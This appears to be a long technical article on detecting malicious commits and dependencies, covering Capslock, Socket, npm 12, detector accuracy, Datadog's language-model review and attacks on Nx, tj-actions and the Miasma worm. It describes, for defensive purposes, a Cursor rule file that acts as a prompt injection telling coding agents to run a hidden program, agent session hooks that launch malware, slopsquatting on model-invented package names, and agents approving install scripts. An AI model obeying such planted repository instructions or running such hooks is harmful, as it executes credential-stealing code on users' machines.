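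The manual's sample configuration ignores four capabilities, including network and file access. The manual advises most projects to ignore the noisy capabilities and watch only five: starting other programs, calling C code, arbitrary execution, unsafe pointers and changes to the system state. The advice is understandable, since network access is common in harmless software, but following it removes alerts on network calls, one of the four signals. It also removes alerts on environment variable reads, because the list of five omits READ_SYSTEM_STATE. The code from the 2022 attack would still raise an alert in most packages, because it started another program. Code that only read the environment variables and sent them elsewhere, as the npm package postinstall-ping did, could raise no alert.

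The command accepts a list of packages and a configuration file, so a team could run it twice with different settings. One run could check for every capability in packages that format, parse or calculate, where network access would be strange. The other could apply the shorter list of capabilities to packages that routinely call outside services.

The recorded file needs the same protection as a scanner's settings, because the check's failure message includes the command for accepting the new capability, and an agent can run that command.

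Updates to Capslock can also cause false alerts. Google warns that the names and meanings of capabilities may change until version 1.0, and MacPorts' *capslock* page listed version 0.3.2 in August 2026. If a new version labels a library function differently, a check against an old record can fail even though nobody changed the code. Running the same version of Capslock on both revisions, as capslock-git-diff does, avoids this.

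### Rust and Java

Capslock's home page lists versions for two other languages, Rust and Java. The Rust Foundation's cargo-capslock is experimental. Harvey's *Measuring Least Privilege* explains that it reports on whole programs rather than the packages within them, so it would find no difference in the date example. It can either analyse the compiled code without running it or record what the program does while running. The first method cannot follow calls from Rust code into the C library beneath it, and the second covers only code that runs. The Java version, JCapsLock, analyses compiled packages without needing their source code and can save snapshots for later comparison. Developers of the three versions are working on a common format for their results. The page lists no version for JavaScript or Python, the languages of npm and PyPI.

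### From the halting problem to capability changes

Two meetings of software security practitioners, held a year apart, give an idea of how familiar this approach is in industry. The Secure Software Supply Chain Center, a research group with funding from the US National Science Foundation, organised both and published summaries without naming the speakers. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) covers a meeting of 12 practitioners from nine companies. None could name a good way to detect malicious commits. Some mentioned capabilities (permissions granted to a package) and sandboxing (running code in isolation), but the group considered both limited.

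One participant compared the task to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Nor can any procedure determine, for every program, whether it will ever behave maliciously, since the harmful step might come after a calculation that may never end.

The comparison rules out a perfect detector but not a useful one. Whether a program will ever make a network call is also undecidable, so Capslock allows some wrong answers. It reports every path it can find to a network function, including paths that never run. The bigger obstacle for reviewers is that malice also depends on what the author meant and what the user agreed to. Even with a perfect list of everything a program will do, they would still have to decide whether there is a good reason for the date formatter to go online.

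The next meeting, in September 2025, brought together ten practitioners from eight companies. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) lists "capability-change diffs" among the new ideas for spotting malicious commits. The participants proposed that reviewers check whether a change gives a package new access to files, processes or the network, as well as reading the code. Two years earlier, Google had suggested monitoring for new capabilities, and capslock-git-diff had been publicly available since at least January 2025.

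## Socket and npm: alerts on new dependencies and install scripts

A new dependency is easy to spot in a diff but hard to judge, because the diff contains none of the package's code. The packages that Guo and colleagues used to time malware detectors averaged about 3,000 lines. At that size, one package and the 79 others typically installed with it would add nearly 240,000 lines to a project. Comnes points out in *Introducing Socket Dependency Overview* (2023) that a package's source on GitHub isn't guaranteed to match the code on npm, so reading it there is not enough either.

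### What Socket looks for

Socket runs its checks when a pull request changes a manifest or lockfile. It reads the code of each new or updated package, without running it, and comments on the pull request if it finds a risk. Its alerts on network access and environment variables use a simpler search than Capslock's. According to Socket, the network alert fires if a package imports a module commonly used for networking or calls its functions. The environment variable alert fires on expressions such as "process.env" in JavaScript and "os.environ" in Python.

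Socket can also report an install script, either in a new package or in a new version of a package that had none before. In one customer's project, an update to version 5.3.5 of styled-components, a popular library for styling web pages, added an install script that displayed a protest message. The script was harmless, but the only sign of it in the project's diff would have been a new version number. Socket's comment linked to the script.

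Many good packages trigger the alerts for network access and environment variable access. Viem is a library for programs that use the Ethereum blockchain, so it has to contact other computers. In a test build of viem from November 2024, Socket found five instances of network access and two of environment variable access. These alerts are accurate, but they don't help a developer decide whether to trust viem.

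Socket has since stopped showing developers most of these raw signals by default. Install script alerts were on by default in 2022, but *Customize your GitHub Issue Alerts* (Comnes, 2022) advised against turning on all of the more than 70 alert types because the result could be very noisy. By the summer of 2024, install scripts blocked pull requests by default. *Announcing New Default Security Policies* (Burckhardt, 2024) then announced that Socket would ignore install scripts by default because the alerts were too noisy.

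Socket's *Customizable Security Policies* describes the three preset policies the company now offers. The strictest policy records install scripts on a dashboard without notifying developers, and the other two ignore them. All three ignore network access and environment variable reads unless the customer turns those alerts on. Socket has moved its "AI-detected potential malware" alert in the opposite direction. In 2024 the default policy only recorded this alert on the dashboard, but now it warns developers on the pull request.

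A rough calculation shows how install scripts could produce so many alerts. Guo and colleagues cite an estimate that only 2.2% of npm packages have one, but a dependency that brings in 79 others gives a scanner 80 packages to check. If each had an independent 2.2% chance of having an install script, there would be an 83% chance that at least one did. The real figure is probably lower because many dependencies share the same few packages, but it is still likely far above 2.2%.

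Customers can turn the alerts back on, but a socket.yml file in the repository overrides the company-wide rules, according to Socket's *Policies*. This file therefore needs the same protection from agents as any other scanner's settings.

### How often package detectors are wrong

Raw signals become more useful when a tool combines them and tracks how they change between versions. *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (Sejfia and Schäfer, 2022) presents Amalfi, an early detector that does this with eleven features. Nine describe the package's contents, including network access, file access, install scripts and code that handles passwords or cookies. Amalfi subtracts the previous version's value for each of these nine from the new one. The other two features are the time between the versions and the type of update, such as major or minor.

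One example is jasmin, a web framework whose version 0.0.3 stole passwords from web forms. The malicious code looked for password fields, read cookies and encoded data for sending. Many harmless packages do all of these things, but the previous version of jasmin did none of them.

For Amalfi, Sejfia and Schäfer trained three classifiers on 1,790 labelled package versions and ran them on all 96,287 public versions published on npm in one week of 2021. Using the classifiers and a search for exact copies of known malware, they found 95 previously unreported malicious versions. Thirty of these had no earlier version for comparison, so detection relied on the package's contents alone.

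The best classifier, a decision tree, raised about 930 false alerts on the first day. The researchers could not check every alert and counted the unchecked ones as false, so the true number may be lower. They then added each day's results to the training data. Over the next six days, the tree caught 44 malicious versions and raised 85 false alerts among about 73,000 versions, so roughly one alert in three was right. But in a separate test on the labelled versions, the tree caught only 43% of the malicious ones.

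Such classifiers also go out of date. Guo and colleagues tested a similar one that caught 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. Attackers had switched to shorter, plainer code, which is harder for a classifier trained on older attacks to distinguish from ordinary software.

Their study is the most thorough recent comparison of detectors. It ran 11 tools on 6,420 malicious packages and 7,288 popular harmless ones. The last column below shows the precision each tool would have if one package in 425 were malicious, which is roughly the share that Montaruli and colleagues found among PyPI uploads:

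| Tool | How it decides | Malicious packages caught | Harmless packages flagged | Precision at one in 425 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the code | Any sensitive function | 98.7% | 85.5% | 0.3% |
| GuardDog | Rules that trace data to the network, and checks on install scripts | 89.9% | 2.5% | 8% |
| GENIE | Stricter rules of the same kind | 46.1% | 0.1% | 53% |
| SocketAI | A language model reads the code | 44.4% | 0.7% | 13% |
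| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with past attacks | 93.8% | 1.5% | 13% |
| GuardDog and IntelGuard | Both must agree | 86.3% | 0.4% | 34% |

Packj reports every sensitive function, so it missed almost no malware but flagged 6,234 of the 7,288 harmless packages. GENIE's high precision rests on only about seven false alerts, and the tool missed more than half of the malware. Popular packages trigger more false alerts than obscure ones, so all of these tools would probably do better on a random sample of npm. The sample used here is the right test of false alerts for a team that mostly installs popular packages. But far fewer than one in 425 of the packages that team picks will be malicious, so precision will be lower.

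SocketAI caught less than half of the malware and IntelGuard caught nearly all of it, though both used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI has the model judge the code and then challenge its own verdict, and Guo and colleagues found that this second step often made the model change a correct answer to a wrong one. IntelGuard first retrieves similar cases from more than 8,000 reports on past attacks. The researchers rebuilt SocketAI from a published description, so Socket's commercial service may perform better than their version did. GPT-4.1 mini is also a small model from 2025, and current models would probably do better with either method.

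A language model can also filter another tool's alerts. GuardDog, an open-source scanner from Datadog, takes about 2.6 seconds per package, so a team can run it on every package and send only the flagged ones to IntelGuard. A package is then reported only if both tools flag it. On the test collection, this would have cut GuardDog's false alerts from about 179 to 29 and lowered recall by less than four percentage points.

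Suppose a team adds 40 dependencies a week and each brings in 79 others. With no overlap, the team would have 3,200 packages to scan. At the rates in the table, GuardDog alone would raise about 79 false alerts a week, and the two tools together about 13. Real projects have a lot of overlap, so both numbers should be much lower, but the filter would still remove about five in six of the false alerts.

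### Automatic approval at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used Socket to decide which packages a person needs to review. In a customer case study, Socket says it automated 95% of Anthropic's dependency reviews. Developers request a package through an internal tool, and Socket scores it. The system automatically approves packages whose scores meet set thresholds, and a person reviews the rest.

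This is a seller's account of its own product, and it describes the 95% variously as the share of reviews automated, a reduction in time spent and a reduction in the need for manual scrutiny. The time savings are plausible. One engineer recalled reviewing 5 to 10 dependencies a day at 15 minutes each, or about 6 to 13 hours in a five-day week, and the case study claims savings of more than five hours.

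But the case study does not report how many automatically approved packages later turned out to be harmful, or how many packages sent for manual review were fine. A system that approved 95% of packages at random would save just as much time, so the figure is not evidence that the reviews are accurate.

*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (Clinton, August 2026) is the company's own account of its defences, and it does not mention Socket. Claude writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, and Clinton lists poisoned dependencies among the main threats. The agents work on remote machines that can contact only approved addresses, so a bad package that the scanner misses can do less damage.

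### Package names that a model invents

An attacker can guess or collect package names that language models invent, register one, and wait for a coding agent to install it. This attack, called slopsquatting, resembles the older trick of registering a misspelling of a popular package name, except that the mistake comes from the model.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often this year's leading models invent package names. Invented names made up 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned. Even the best model mentioned invented packages 1,098 times in 39,969 prompts. Those mentions included only 605 different names. Many names were repeated, which makes them more useful to an attacker. Some of the invented names already belonged to real packages, at least one of which contained malware. An earlier study by Spracklen found more invented names in JavaScript than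 in Python, but every 2026 model did worse in Python.

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) found much lower rates on realistic work. Six models wrote code for 189 programming tasks from a standard benchmark and invented almost no package names. To get enough invented names to test a detector, the researchers added 100 stress-test prompts, some of which asked for a made-up library. The rate evidently depends on the prompts, so a team whose developers ask for common tasks with familiar libraries may rarely see an invented name.

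When an agent tries to install a package that it invented, the installation usually fails and the agent corrects itself. The danger is that someone has registered the name, because then the installation succeeds and the agent has no reason to recheck the package. Checking that a package exists is therefore a weak defence. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a developer's own computer and found that half of the package names they invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes.

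An alert on every new dependency would catch these cases if the reviewer looks up the package. Socket's default policy warns about names that resemble popular ones, but a model may invent a name unlike any of them. Low popularity is a better clue, since few people will have installed a package that someone registered last week, but by default Socket only records that signal on its dashboard.

In August 2026 an attacker flooded npm with packages that may have been meant for this purpose. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* reports that more than 700 appeared within 48 hours and that its researchers were tracking 788. The one they describe in detail posed as a small library for mobile payments, with the sort of name a model might make up. But the researchers write only that the names "appear" to be slopsquats or random misspellings, and they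 do not match any to a model's output. The campaign shows how easily an attacker can register hundreds of names, but it is weak evidence that any agent installed one of the packages.

None of the packages used an install script. The one the researchers describe could still have triggered two of the four signals, because it was a new dependency in the project's diff and contained a network call. A scan for environment variable reads would not have helped, because the package did not collect passwords or tokens itself but downloaded a second program that could.

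### npm 12 and the list of allowed scripts

npm 12 blocks install scripts by default. A developer can list the packages that have them, then approve or deny each one with a command. GitHub advises developers to commit the resulting list, in package.json, with the rest of the code. The block also covers packages that have no install script but contain native code, which npm used to compile automatically. Dependencies from a Git repository or a web address, rather than the registry, need separate permission.

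With this default in place, a team can watch for new approvals in package.json instead of needing an alert for every install script in its dependencies. New approvals should be rare, because few packages need an install script. NodeSource's *Blocking Install Scripts Is Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) names bcrypt, canvas and better-sqlite3 as common ones that do. They download or build a compiled component during installation. For each new approval, the reviewer has to decide whether the package should be able to run commands on every machine that installs the project.

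An agent can also run the approval command, and doing so is the obvious fix when a package doesn't work because npm skipped its install script. The script may then run on the agent's machine before a reviewer sees the new entry in the diff. Holding the merge still protects colleagues' computers and the CI runners, but protecting the agent's machine requires stopping the agent from approving scripts.

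The project's own scripts need a separate alert. npm 12 blocks only dependencies' scripts, according to Stephane Robert's blog, so a command that an agent adds to the project's install scripts will run the next time anyone installs the project.

WordPress is considering a strict version of this policy. *Implement `ignore-scripts` to harden npm usage*, a proposal that the contributor johnbillion opened in early 2026, cites the Shai-Hulud worm as a reason to stop running install scripts automatically. It also mentions that WordPress had just added an install script of its own. The project removed that script a few months later, after it caused failures in tests run by hosting companies.

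In the autumn another contributor reviewed and submitted code that Claude Code had written for the new policy. The policy blocks every dependency's install script and makes the installation fail if a package has a script that nobody has reviewed. It also refuses dependencies from Git repositories, web addresses and local archive files. It uses npm 11, which already offers these settings as options, because WordPress has paused its upgrade to npm 12.

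If WordPress adopts this policy, any later approval of an install script will be easy to spot because every other entry in the list will be a denial. A diff alert would also need to cover .npmrc, the file that makes installation fail when a script hasn't been reviewed, since an edit there could weaken the policy without changing the list. In November 2026 the change had passed review but was still waiting for a second opinion from a named maintainer. The delay is sensible for a change to the project's own defences, especially one that an AI system wrote.

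### Malware that runs on import

npm 12 closes the route that attackers have used most. Malicious install commands appeared in 72% of the malware that Guo and colleagues examined. By Socket's account, almost every worm and credential stealer that hit npm between late 2025 and the release of npm 12 ran during installation.

But malicious code can also run later, when a program imports the installed package. Node.js (the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser) then executes the top-level code in the package's main file, even if the program never calls any of the package's functions. The packages in the August campaign worked this way, so npm 12 would have let them run. They appeared only a month after npm 12's release, but one campaign cannot show that attackers are changing their methods in response.

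A coding agent may import a package only a few minutes after installing it. The agent normally runs the project's tests to check its change, and the tests import the package. Any malicious code in the package can then run before a pull request exists, just as an install script could.

A scanner can still find malicious code in the package's files before anyone imports it. This is harder if the package contains only a short piece of code that downloads the rest later, as NodeSource warns. The scanner then has little evidence except a network call, which Socket's preset policies ignore when it is the only signal.

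Node.js also has a permission system. When a developer turns it on, a program cannot use the network, start other programs or write files without explicit permission. NodeSource recommends it as an extra layer of protection, although the Node.js project does not consider it a defence against malicious code. It does not restrict environment variable reads, so malicious code can still collect secrets and only needs a way to send them out. The permissions also apply to the whole program, so a web shop that needs the network to take payments has to grant network access to every package it imports.

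## Nx, tj-actions and Miasma: malicious commits to build and configuration files

An attacker can change a project's own files, especially those that run when someone builds, tests or releases the software, instead of publishing a bad package. In March 2025 an attacker planted code in tj-actions/changed-files, a component that about 23,000 repositories used in their CI workflows. In August 2025 an attacker stole the publishing token of Nx, a build system for JavaScript projects. In June 2026 a worm called Miasma added hidden programs to more than a hundred repositories.

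A build script alert could have flagged the malicious commits in all of these attacks, but only if it used a broad list of build scripts and scanned changes made outside pull requests.

### Nx: a commit that stole a publishing token

The malicious Nx commit edited publish-resolve-data.js, a script that the project runs when it releases a new version. According to *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, the added code read the project's npm token from an environment variable, sent it to an outside address and then stopped the release with an error. The token works like a password, so anyone who has it can publish new versions of the project's packages. The paper's language model classified the commit as malicious in a later test.

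An environment variable alert would fire on this commit, because the code reads the token by name. A network alert would fire only if it searched for web addresses or common transfer commands. A search for JavaScript's network functions would miss the line, because the script sends the token by starting curl, a separate command-line program. A dependency alert would not fire, because the commit added no dependency. A build script alert would fire only if the tool's list of files included publish-resolve-data.js, which looks like any other source file even though the release workflow runs it. A tool that traces values would have the strongest evidence, because it could show that the new code takes a secret from the environment and sends it out.

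The attacker got this code to run without anyone merging it. Nx's advisory, which OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025) reproduces, explains how. On 21 August the Nx team merged a workflow that checked pull request titles. A flaw made the workflow run any commands in a title, and it could write to the repository even when a stranger opened the pull request. The team removed the workflow from the main branch the next day, after someone described the flaw on X, but older branches still contained it.

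At 5:04 pm US Eastern time on 24 August, the attacker opened a pull request, probably against one of those older branches, with commands in the title. The commands started the publishing workflow, which had access to the npm token, on the malicious commit. By 5:11 pm the attacker was deleting traces of the run. According to the advisory, the commit was in a fork, a separate copy of the repository, but Strumpflohner reports in *S1ngularity*, Nx's postmortem, that the attacker created a new branch in the Nx repository itself. No one approved the change in either account.

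An alert that blocks merging would not have stopped this theft, which took about seven minutes, but it could have prevented most of the harm. The first malicious releases appeared on 26 August, about 49 hours after the pull request, so a maintainer who had read the alert could have replaced the token before then. The team learned of the commit on 27 August, when the attack was over. The alert would also have had to be stored outside the pull request, which has since been deleted along with any comments on it.

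A build script alert might have helped earlier, since the flawed workflow arrived in an ordinary pull request on 21 August. Its author made an honest mistake, and to catch it the reviewer would have had to notice that the workflow had write permission and ran text from strangers. The team turned on CodeQL the day after the merge, but it reported nothing critical, presumably because the workflow was no longer on the main branch.

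### From the token to malicious releases

With the token, the attacker published eight malicious versions of nx in about two hours, along with malicious versions of seven related packages. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* notes that these went directly to npm and did not alter the source repository, so a diff alert on Nx's code would have had no change to flag. An install script in the packages searched each victim's machine for credentials and posted them to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account. It also tried to use AI tools on the machine, such as Claude and Gemini, to find files worth stealing. npm removed the main packages after about four hours. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm*, an article about the later attack, reports that the Nx attack affected 2,180 GitHub accounts and 7,200 repositories.

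In a project that used Nx, the diff would have contained at most a new version number. Some victims had no diff at all, because Nx Console, an extension for the VS Code editor, installed the latest version of nx whenever it started in order to check the version number. Opening the editor was enough to run the malware, even for people with no Nx project.

The malicious packages lacked provenance, a signed record of the pipeline that built a package. Recent genuine versions of Nx had it, but npm also installs packages that lack it. A dependency alert could warn when a new version of a package lacks the provenance that earlier versions had, which is probably rarer than a new install script. Nx no longer keeps an npm token in its pipeline, and a person must now approve each release.

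### tj-actions: secrets printed to build logs

GitHub Actions workflows can use components, called actions, that other people maintain. The action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a pull request changed, which is one of the first steps in a diff alert. Aqua Security found the malicious code in dist/index.js, the built file that runs when a workflow uses the action.

The code contained encoded commands that downloaded a script from GitHub's site for sharing code snippets, according to *Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025), one of the first reports of the attack. The script searched the memory of the runner's main process for values marked as secret, and the action then printed them to the build log in encoded form. Anyone can read the build logs of a public repository, so the attacker did not need to send the secrets anywhere.

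An alert for environment variable reads would have missed this commit, because the code took the secrets from memory. A rule for detecting secrets leaving the machine would also have missed it, because the code's network call was to download a script. An ordinary text search would not have found that call, because the command was inside the encoded text. The commit was titled "lock file maintenance", but the harmful code was in the action's program. Better clues were the long encoded string and the change that made an action for listing files run other programs.

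Three days earlier, the same attacker had compromised reviewdog/action-setup, an action that installs a code review tool. Wiz's *New GitHub Action supply chain attack* (2025) explains that this version needed no download because the attacker put all of the encoded code in install.sh. The code also read the runner's memory and printed to the log. A build script change was therefore the only one of the four signals in that commit. Datadog's language model classified this commit as malicious too, although Lamb and colleagues present it as the tj-actions commit.

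### How the attacker reached tj-actions

Gil, Hahami and colleagues, in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, traced the attack to SpotBugs, a tool for finding bugs in Java programs. In December 2024 the attacker opened a pull request that changed mvnw, a script that starts the build. A workflow ran the changed script and exposed a maintainer's access token.

After waiting three months, the attacker used the token on 11 March 2025 to give a new account access to another SpotBugs repository. That account pushed a branch with a malicious workflow. The branch existed for about one second, from 10:52:22 to 10:52:23 UTC, which was long enough to start the workflow. The workflow leaked the token of someone who also maintained reviewdog.

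That evening, the attacker switched reviewdog's action to the malicious code from 18:42 to 20:31. A tj-actions workflow ran it and leaked a token with write access to changed-files. The attacker first used this access against Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, whose workflow leaked a token at 15:10 on 14 March. Coinbase told the researchers that the attack did no damage. At 16:57, the attacker widened the attack to everyone else who used changed-files.

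Both SpotBugs steps changed a build script, so an alert might have exposed the attack before it reached tj-actions. The one-second branch had no pull request, so the alert would have had to run on every push.

### Moved tags

Most workflows refer to an action by a tag, a name such as v35 that points to one commit. Anyone with write access to the action's repository can move the tag to a different commit. *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (Esler, 2025) reports that the attacker moved all 361 tags of changed-files at 16:57 UTC. Workflows that used v35 then ran different code, although their own files had not changed.

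None of the files in the affected projects changed, so no pull request there showed this change and no diff alert could have fired, whatever its rules. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Traced to Leaked SpotBugs Token* reports that 218 repositories exposed secrets, far fewer than the 23,000 that used the action.

It is unclear whether a pull request existed even in the tj-actions repository. Gil and colleagues write that the attacker added the malicious commit to a genuine pull request from Renovate, a bot that updates dependencies, which then merged automatically. Renovate's author disagrees in a Hacker News discussion, *Tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action Compromised*, recalling that the commit only imitated one of Renovate's and was not on any branch. This account was partly from memory because the repository was offline, but Gil and colleagues' later summary of the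 whole attack mentions only the moved tags, which fits it better. If Renovate's author is right, a scan of pull requests would have missed the code at its source too. GitHub's audit log may not help either, since it does not record tag changes for organisations on the free plan.

Teams can make these changes show up in their diffs by referring to an action by its commit hash, which always identifies the same code. Moving a tag then has no effect, and each update changes a line in a workflow file, where a build script alert can find it. But an action may use other actions. Wiz warned that five other reviewdog actions used action-setup, so people who used any of them could be affected whichever version they had chosen. A tool therefore has to check the references inside each action as well as those in the project's workflows.

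Waiting also helps when an attack is found quickly. In November 2026, StepSecurity's *Changelog* announced a check that holds back very new versions of actions. StepSecurity, which sells security tools for CI, detected the tj-actions attack on the day the tags were moved, when its monitoring showed a runner contacting an unexpected address. A waiting period would protect against a similar attack only if the period started when the tag was moved, because the tj-actions version numbers were old.

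### Miasma: settings files that start a hidden program

On 3 June 2026 a commit titled as a dependency update appeared in mantine-datatable, a component for displaying tables on web pages. Within 49 seconds, the same commit appeared in four more of the maintainer's repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* reports that it updated no dependencies. It added a 4.3 MB program, .github/setup.js, and changed five small files so that common tools would start it:

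- Settings files for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, ran the program when an agent session began.
- A rule file for Cursor told the agent to run the program as part of setting up the project.
- A task file for VS Code ran it when someone opened the folder.
- An edited test command in package.json ran it when someone tested the project.

In other repositories the worm used files from Composer and Bundler, the package managers for PHP and Ruby. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* notes that most of these tools ask developers to trust a folder when they first open it, but that people tend to accept without reading. Once running, the program collected credentials for cloud services, npm and GitHub, then used the stolen GitHub tokens to infect more repositories.

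SafeDep's first list had 123 repositories. When the company checked again on 11 June, 86 of them still contained the program. So did 37 repositories not on the list, so the worm reached at least 160 repositories. The infected repositories had the program on 665 branches in total. The true number is probably higher, since GitHub's code search covers only each repository's default branch. According to SafeDep, most of the owners who had removed the program had a security team.

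Alerts on network calls and environment variable reads would probably not have fired on the commit, because the attacker had encrypted the main part of the program. A dependency alert would not have fired either, despite the title. A build script alert that covered package.json would have fired on the test command, but the reviewer would also have needed to notice the other launchers, because reverting only that edit would have left four ways to start the program.

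The Cursor rule is the hardest of these files for a tool to assess because its command is inside an instruction written in ordinary English. SafeDep describes it as a prompt injection that comes with the repository. A tool that checks only the fields where settings files normally store commands would miss it.

### Which files count as build scripts

Across these attacks, a build script change is the only signal that every malicious commit contained:

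| Signal | Nx | reviewdog | tj-actions | Miasma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network call | Yes, to send the token | No | Yes, but only in encoded text | Only in the encrypted program |
| Environment variable read | Yes | No, it read memory | No, it read memory | None visible |
| New dependency | No | No | None reported | No |
| Build script change | Yes, a release script | Yes, an install script | Yes, if the action's built file counts | Yes, five files |

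A narrow list of build scripts would have missed some of these changes. By 2026 the list needs at least the following kinds of file:

| Kind of file | Examples | When the commands run | Where attackers used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package scripts | package.json, composer.json, Gemfile | During installation or testing | Miasma |
| Build files and launchers | binding.gyp, mvnw | During installation or a build | Miasma's npm packages, SpotBugs |
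| CI workflows | Files in .github/workflows | On a push, a pull request or a manual start | SpotBugs |
| Release and setup scripts | publish-resolve-data.js, install.sh | When a workflow or action calls them | Nx, reviewdog |
| An action's built code | dist/index.js | When any project's workflow uses the action | tj-actions |
| Editor tasks | .vscode/tasks.json | When someone opens the folder | Miasma |
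| Agent hooks | .claude/settings.json, .gemini/settings.json | When an agent session starts | Miasma |
| Agent rules | Files in .cursor/rules | When the agent follows them | Miasma |

The table includes binding.gyp because Miasma also spread through 57 npm packages that used this file to run code during installation without an install script. npm 12 blocks this technique by default.

A team can list many of these files by path, because the tools that read them look in fixed places. VS Code, for example, reads a project's tasks from .vscode/tasks.json. But the scripts that these files call can have any name and be in any folder, as publish-resolve-data.js shows. To cover those scripts, the alerting tool has to read each workflow, hook and package script, find the files it starts, and add them to the list. It should do this for the code both before and after a change, because a change that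 points a workflow at a different script could otherwise leave the new script uncovered.

### What the longer list costs

Each file type added to the list creates more false alerts. The imaginary team with 500 pull requests a week would already get about 35 alerts from CI files. If the added file types are changed in another 1% of pull requests, the team would get five more alerts a week and spend another 25 to 75 minutes reading them.

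The new kinds of file also have legitimate uses. Tenable, a security company, notes that developers use session hooks to prepare an agent's environment, load credentials and check tool versions. Loading credentials is especially hard to alert on correctly, because it looks like the start of a theft. Teams also edit agent rules whenever an agent keeps making the same mistake.

The tool can avoid much of this noise by checking which part of the file changed. In package.json, only edits to the script commands need a build script alert. In an agent's settings, the alert can cover hooks and ignore preferences such as the choice of model. A VS Code task that runs when someone opens the folder deserves an alert more than one that a user starts manually. Agent rules have no separate field for commands, so a person or a language model has to read them.

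Combinations of changes can determine which alerts come first. The mantine-datatable commit added a multi-megabyte script along with files that ran it automatically in five ways, and few harmless changes are likely to do both. A rule for that combination would not match the Nx commit, which edited an existing script, but a rule for code that reads a secret and contacts an outside address would.

A tool can also compare a commit's title with its contents. The mantine-datatable commit was titled as a dependency update but changed only a test command in package.json. Other Miasma commits had different titles, including "Update README.md", so the tool should check any title that names a specific kind of change. Honest developers sometimes write careless titles, so a mismatch is better used to raise an alert's priority than to block a merge.

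Built files such as dist/index.js need different treatment because they can change with each release and are usually too long and compressed for anyone to read. A project can have CI rebuild the file from its source code and raise an alert if the result differs from the file in the repository. Harmless releases would then pass without an alert, provided the build gives the same result every time.

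### Pushes that skip the pull request

Miasma pushed its commits directly to mantine-datatable, using the maintainer's access. According to GitHub's logs, the attacker had a token the maintainer's command-line tool had created in January, about five months before the attack. A rule requiring pull requests on the main branch could have stopped the push if it also applied to the maintainer. But the worm put most of its commits on side branches, which teams often leave unprotected. The maintainers of one infected project, MeterSphere's helm-chart, cleaned their default branch on 8 June, but three days later the program was still on three other branches.

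Nx protected its main branch, but the attacker didn't need to change it because the publishing workflow could run code from outside that branch with access to the npm token. Nx now requires a team member to approve every workflow run that an outside contributor triggers.

An alert that covers these routes has to run on every push to every branch and whenever a tag moves. It also can't be an ordinary CI workflow, because the messages of the Nx commit and all 808 Miasma commits that SafeDep catalogued included a marker that makes GitHub skip CI, which could have skipped the scan too. A separate service that GitHub notifies of each push would still run. It can also check a branch that exists for one second, since Snyk demonstrates that a commit remains available on GitHub after its branch is gone.

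Scanning every push produces more alerts, because developers push unfinished work many times before opening a pull request. To limit these, a team could check side branches only for build script changes, and report each commit once even if it later appears in a pull request. It should not exempt trusted authors or old commits, because all but three of the 808 Miasma commits used a real maintainer's name, and the attacker had backdated them, some as far as 2013.

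Diff alerts don't help against a malicious file once it is on the main branch. If an agent starts a new branch from there, the file is in both versions, so the diff doesn't show it. The agent may also run the hidden program as soon as its session begins, before it has changed a line. A team therefore needs to scan the full contents of every branch when it first sets up diff alerts, and again after any attack.

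Miasma also changes files outside the repository. Tenable found that the worm searches a developer's home directory for the settings files of AI tools and adds a hook to them. That hook can run in every project the developer opens, including clean ones, and finding it requires checking the computer itself.

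## Datadog's language-model review of every pull request

Lists of file paths and suspicious functions catch only the changes that someone thought to list. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, uses a language model to read each change to its own code and judge whether the change is malicious. Lamb and colleagues report that this system, called BewAIre, screens nearly 10,000 pull requests a week.

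BewAIre is meant to decide whether a new network call is justified, a judgment that Capslock and Socket's raw alerts leave to a person.

### How BewAIre reviews a change

BewAIre takes the diff of each pull request, puts it into a standard form and adds context, such as who wrote the change and what kind of repository it belongs to. The model then classifies the change as malicious or benign and writes an explanation. When it classifies a change as malicious, Datadog's security engineers receive an alert and instructions for checking the verdict. By early 2026 the system also reviewed direct pushes. It runs in response to GitHub's event notifications rather than as a workflow in the repository, so a commit message that makes GitHub skip CI should not stop it.

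The model can use clues unrelated to the four signals. When Datadog tested BewAIre on the malicious Nx commit, the model's explanation included the stolen token, but also the marker for skipping CI and an author with no apparent link to the project. Its explanation for the tj-actions attack included a misleading commit message and a missing signature.

Such explanations save a reviewer time, but they can be wrong even when the verdict is right. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, most of them small. On F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, the models scored 0.69 at recognising the general kind of malicious behaviour in a package and 0.48 at identifying the specific behaviour. They also often flagged safe packages, and the paper recommends using models to choose what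 a person should read.

Lamb and colleagues reduced BewAIre's false alarms mainly by improving its instructions and test data, and less by switching to newer models. They added descriptions of common mistakes to the instructions and excluded patterns they considered safe, such as demo environments, although each exclusion also removes some coverage.

### A cheap filter and an investigating agent

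A single model had to be cheap enough to run on every pull request and good enough to judge the difficult ones. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues describe in *From single pull requests to full software packages* how Datadog later divided the work between two models.

Every change first goes through a filter that checks only whether anything looks suspicious. The filter runs on an inexpensive model, usually the best of the previous generation or a fast version from the current generation. If nothing looks suspicious, the review ends.

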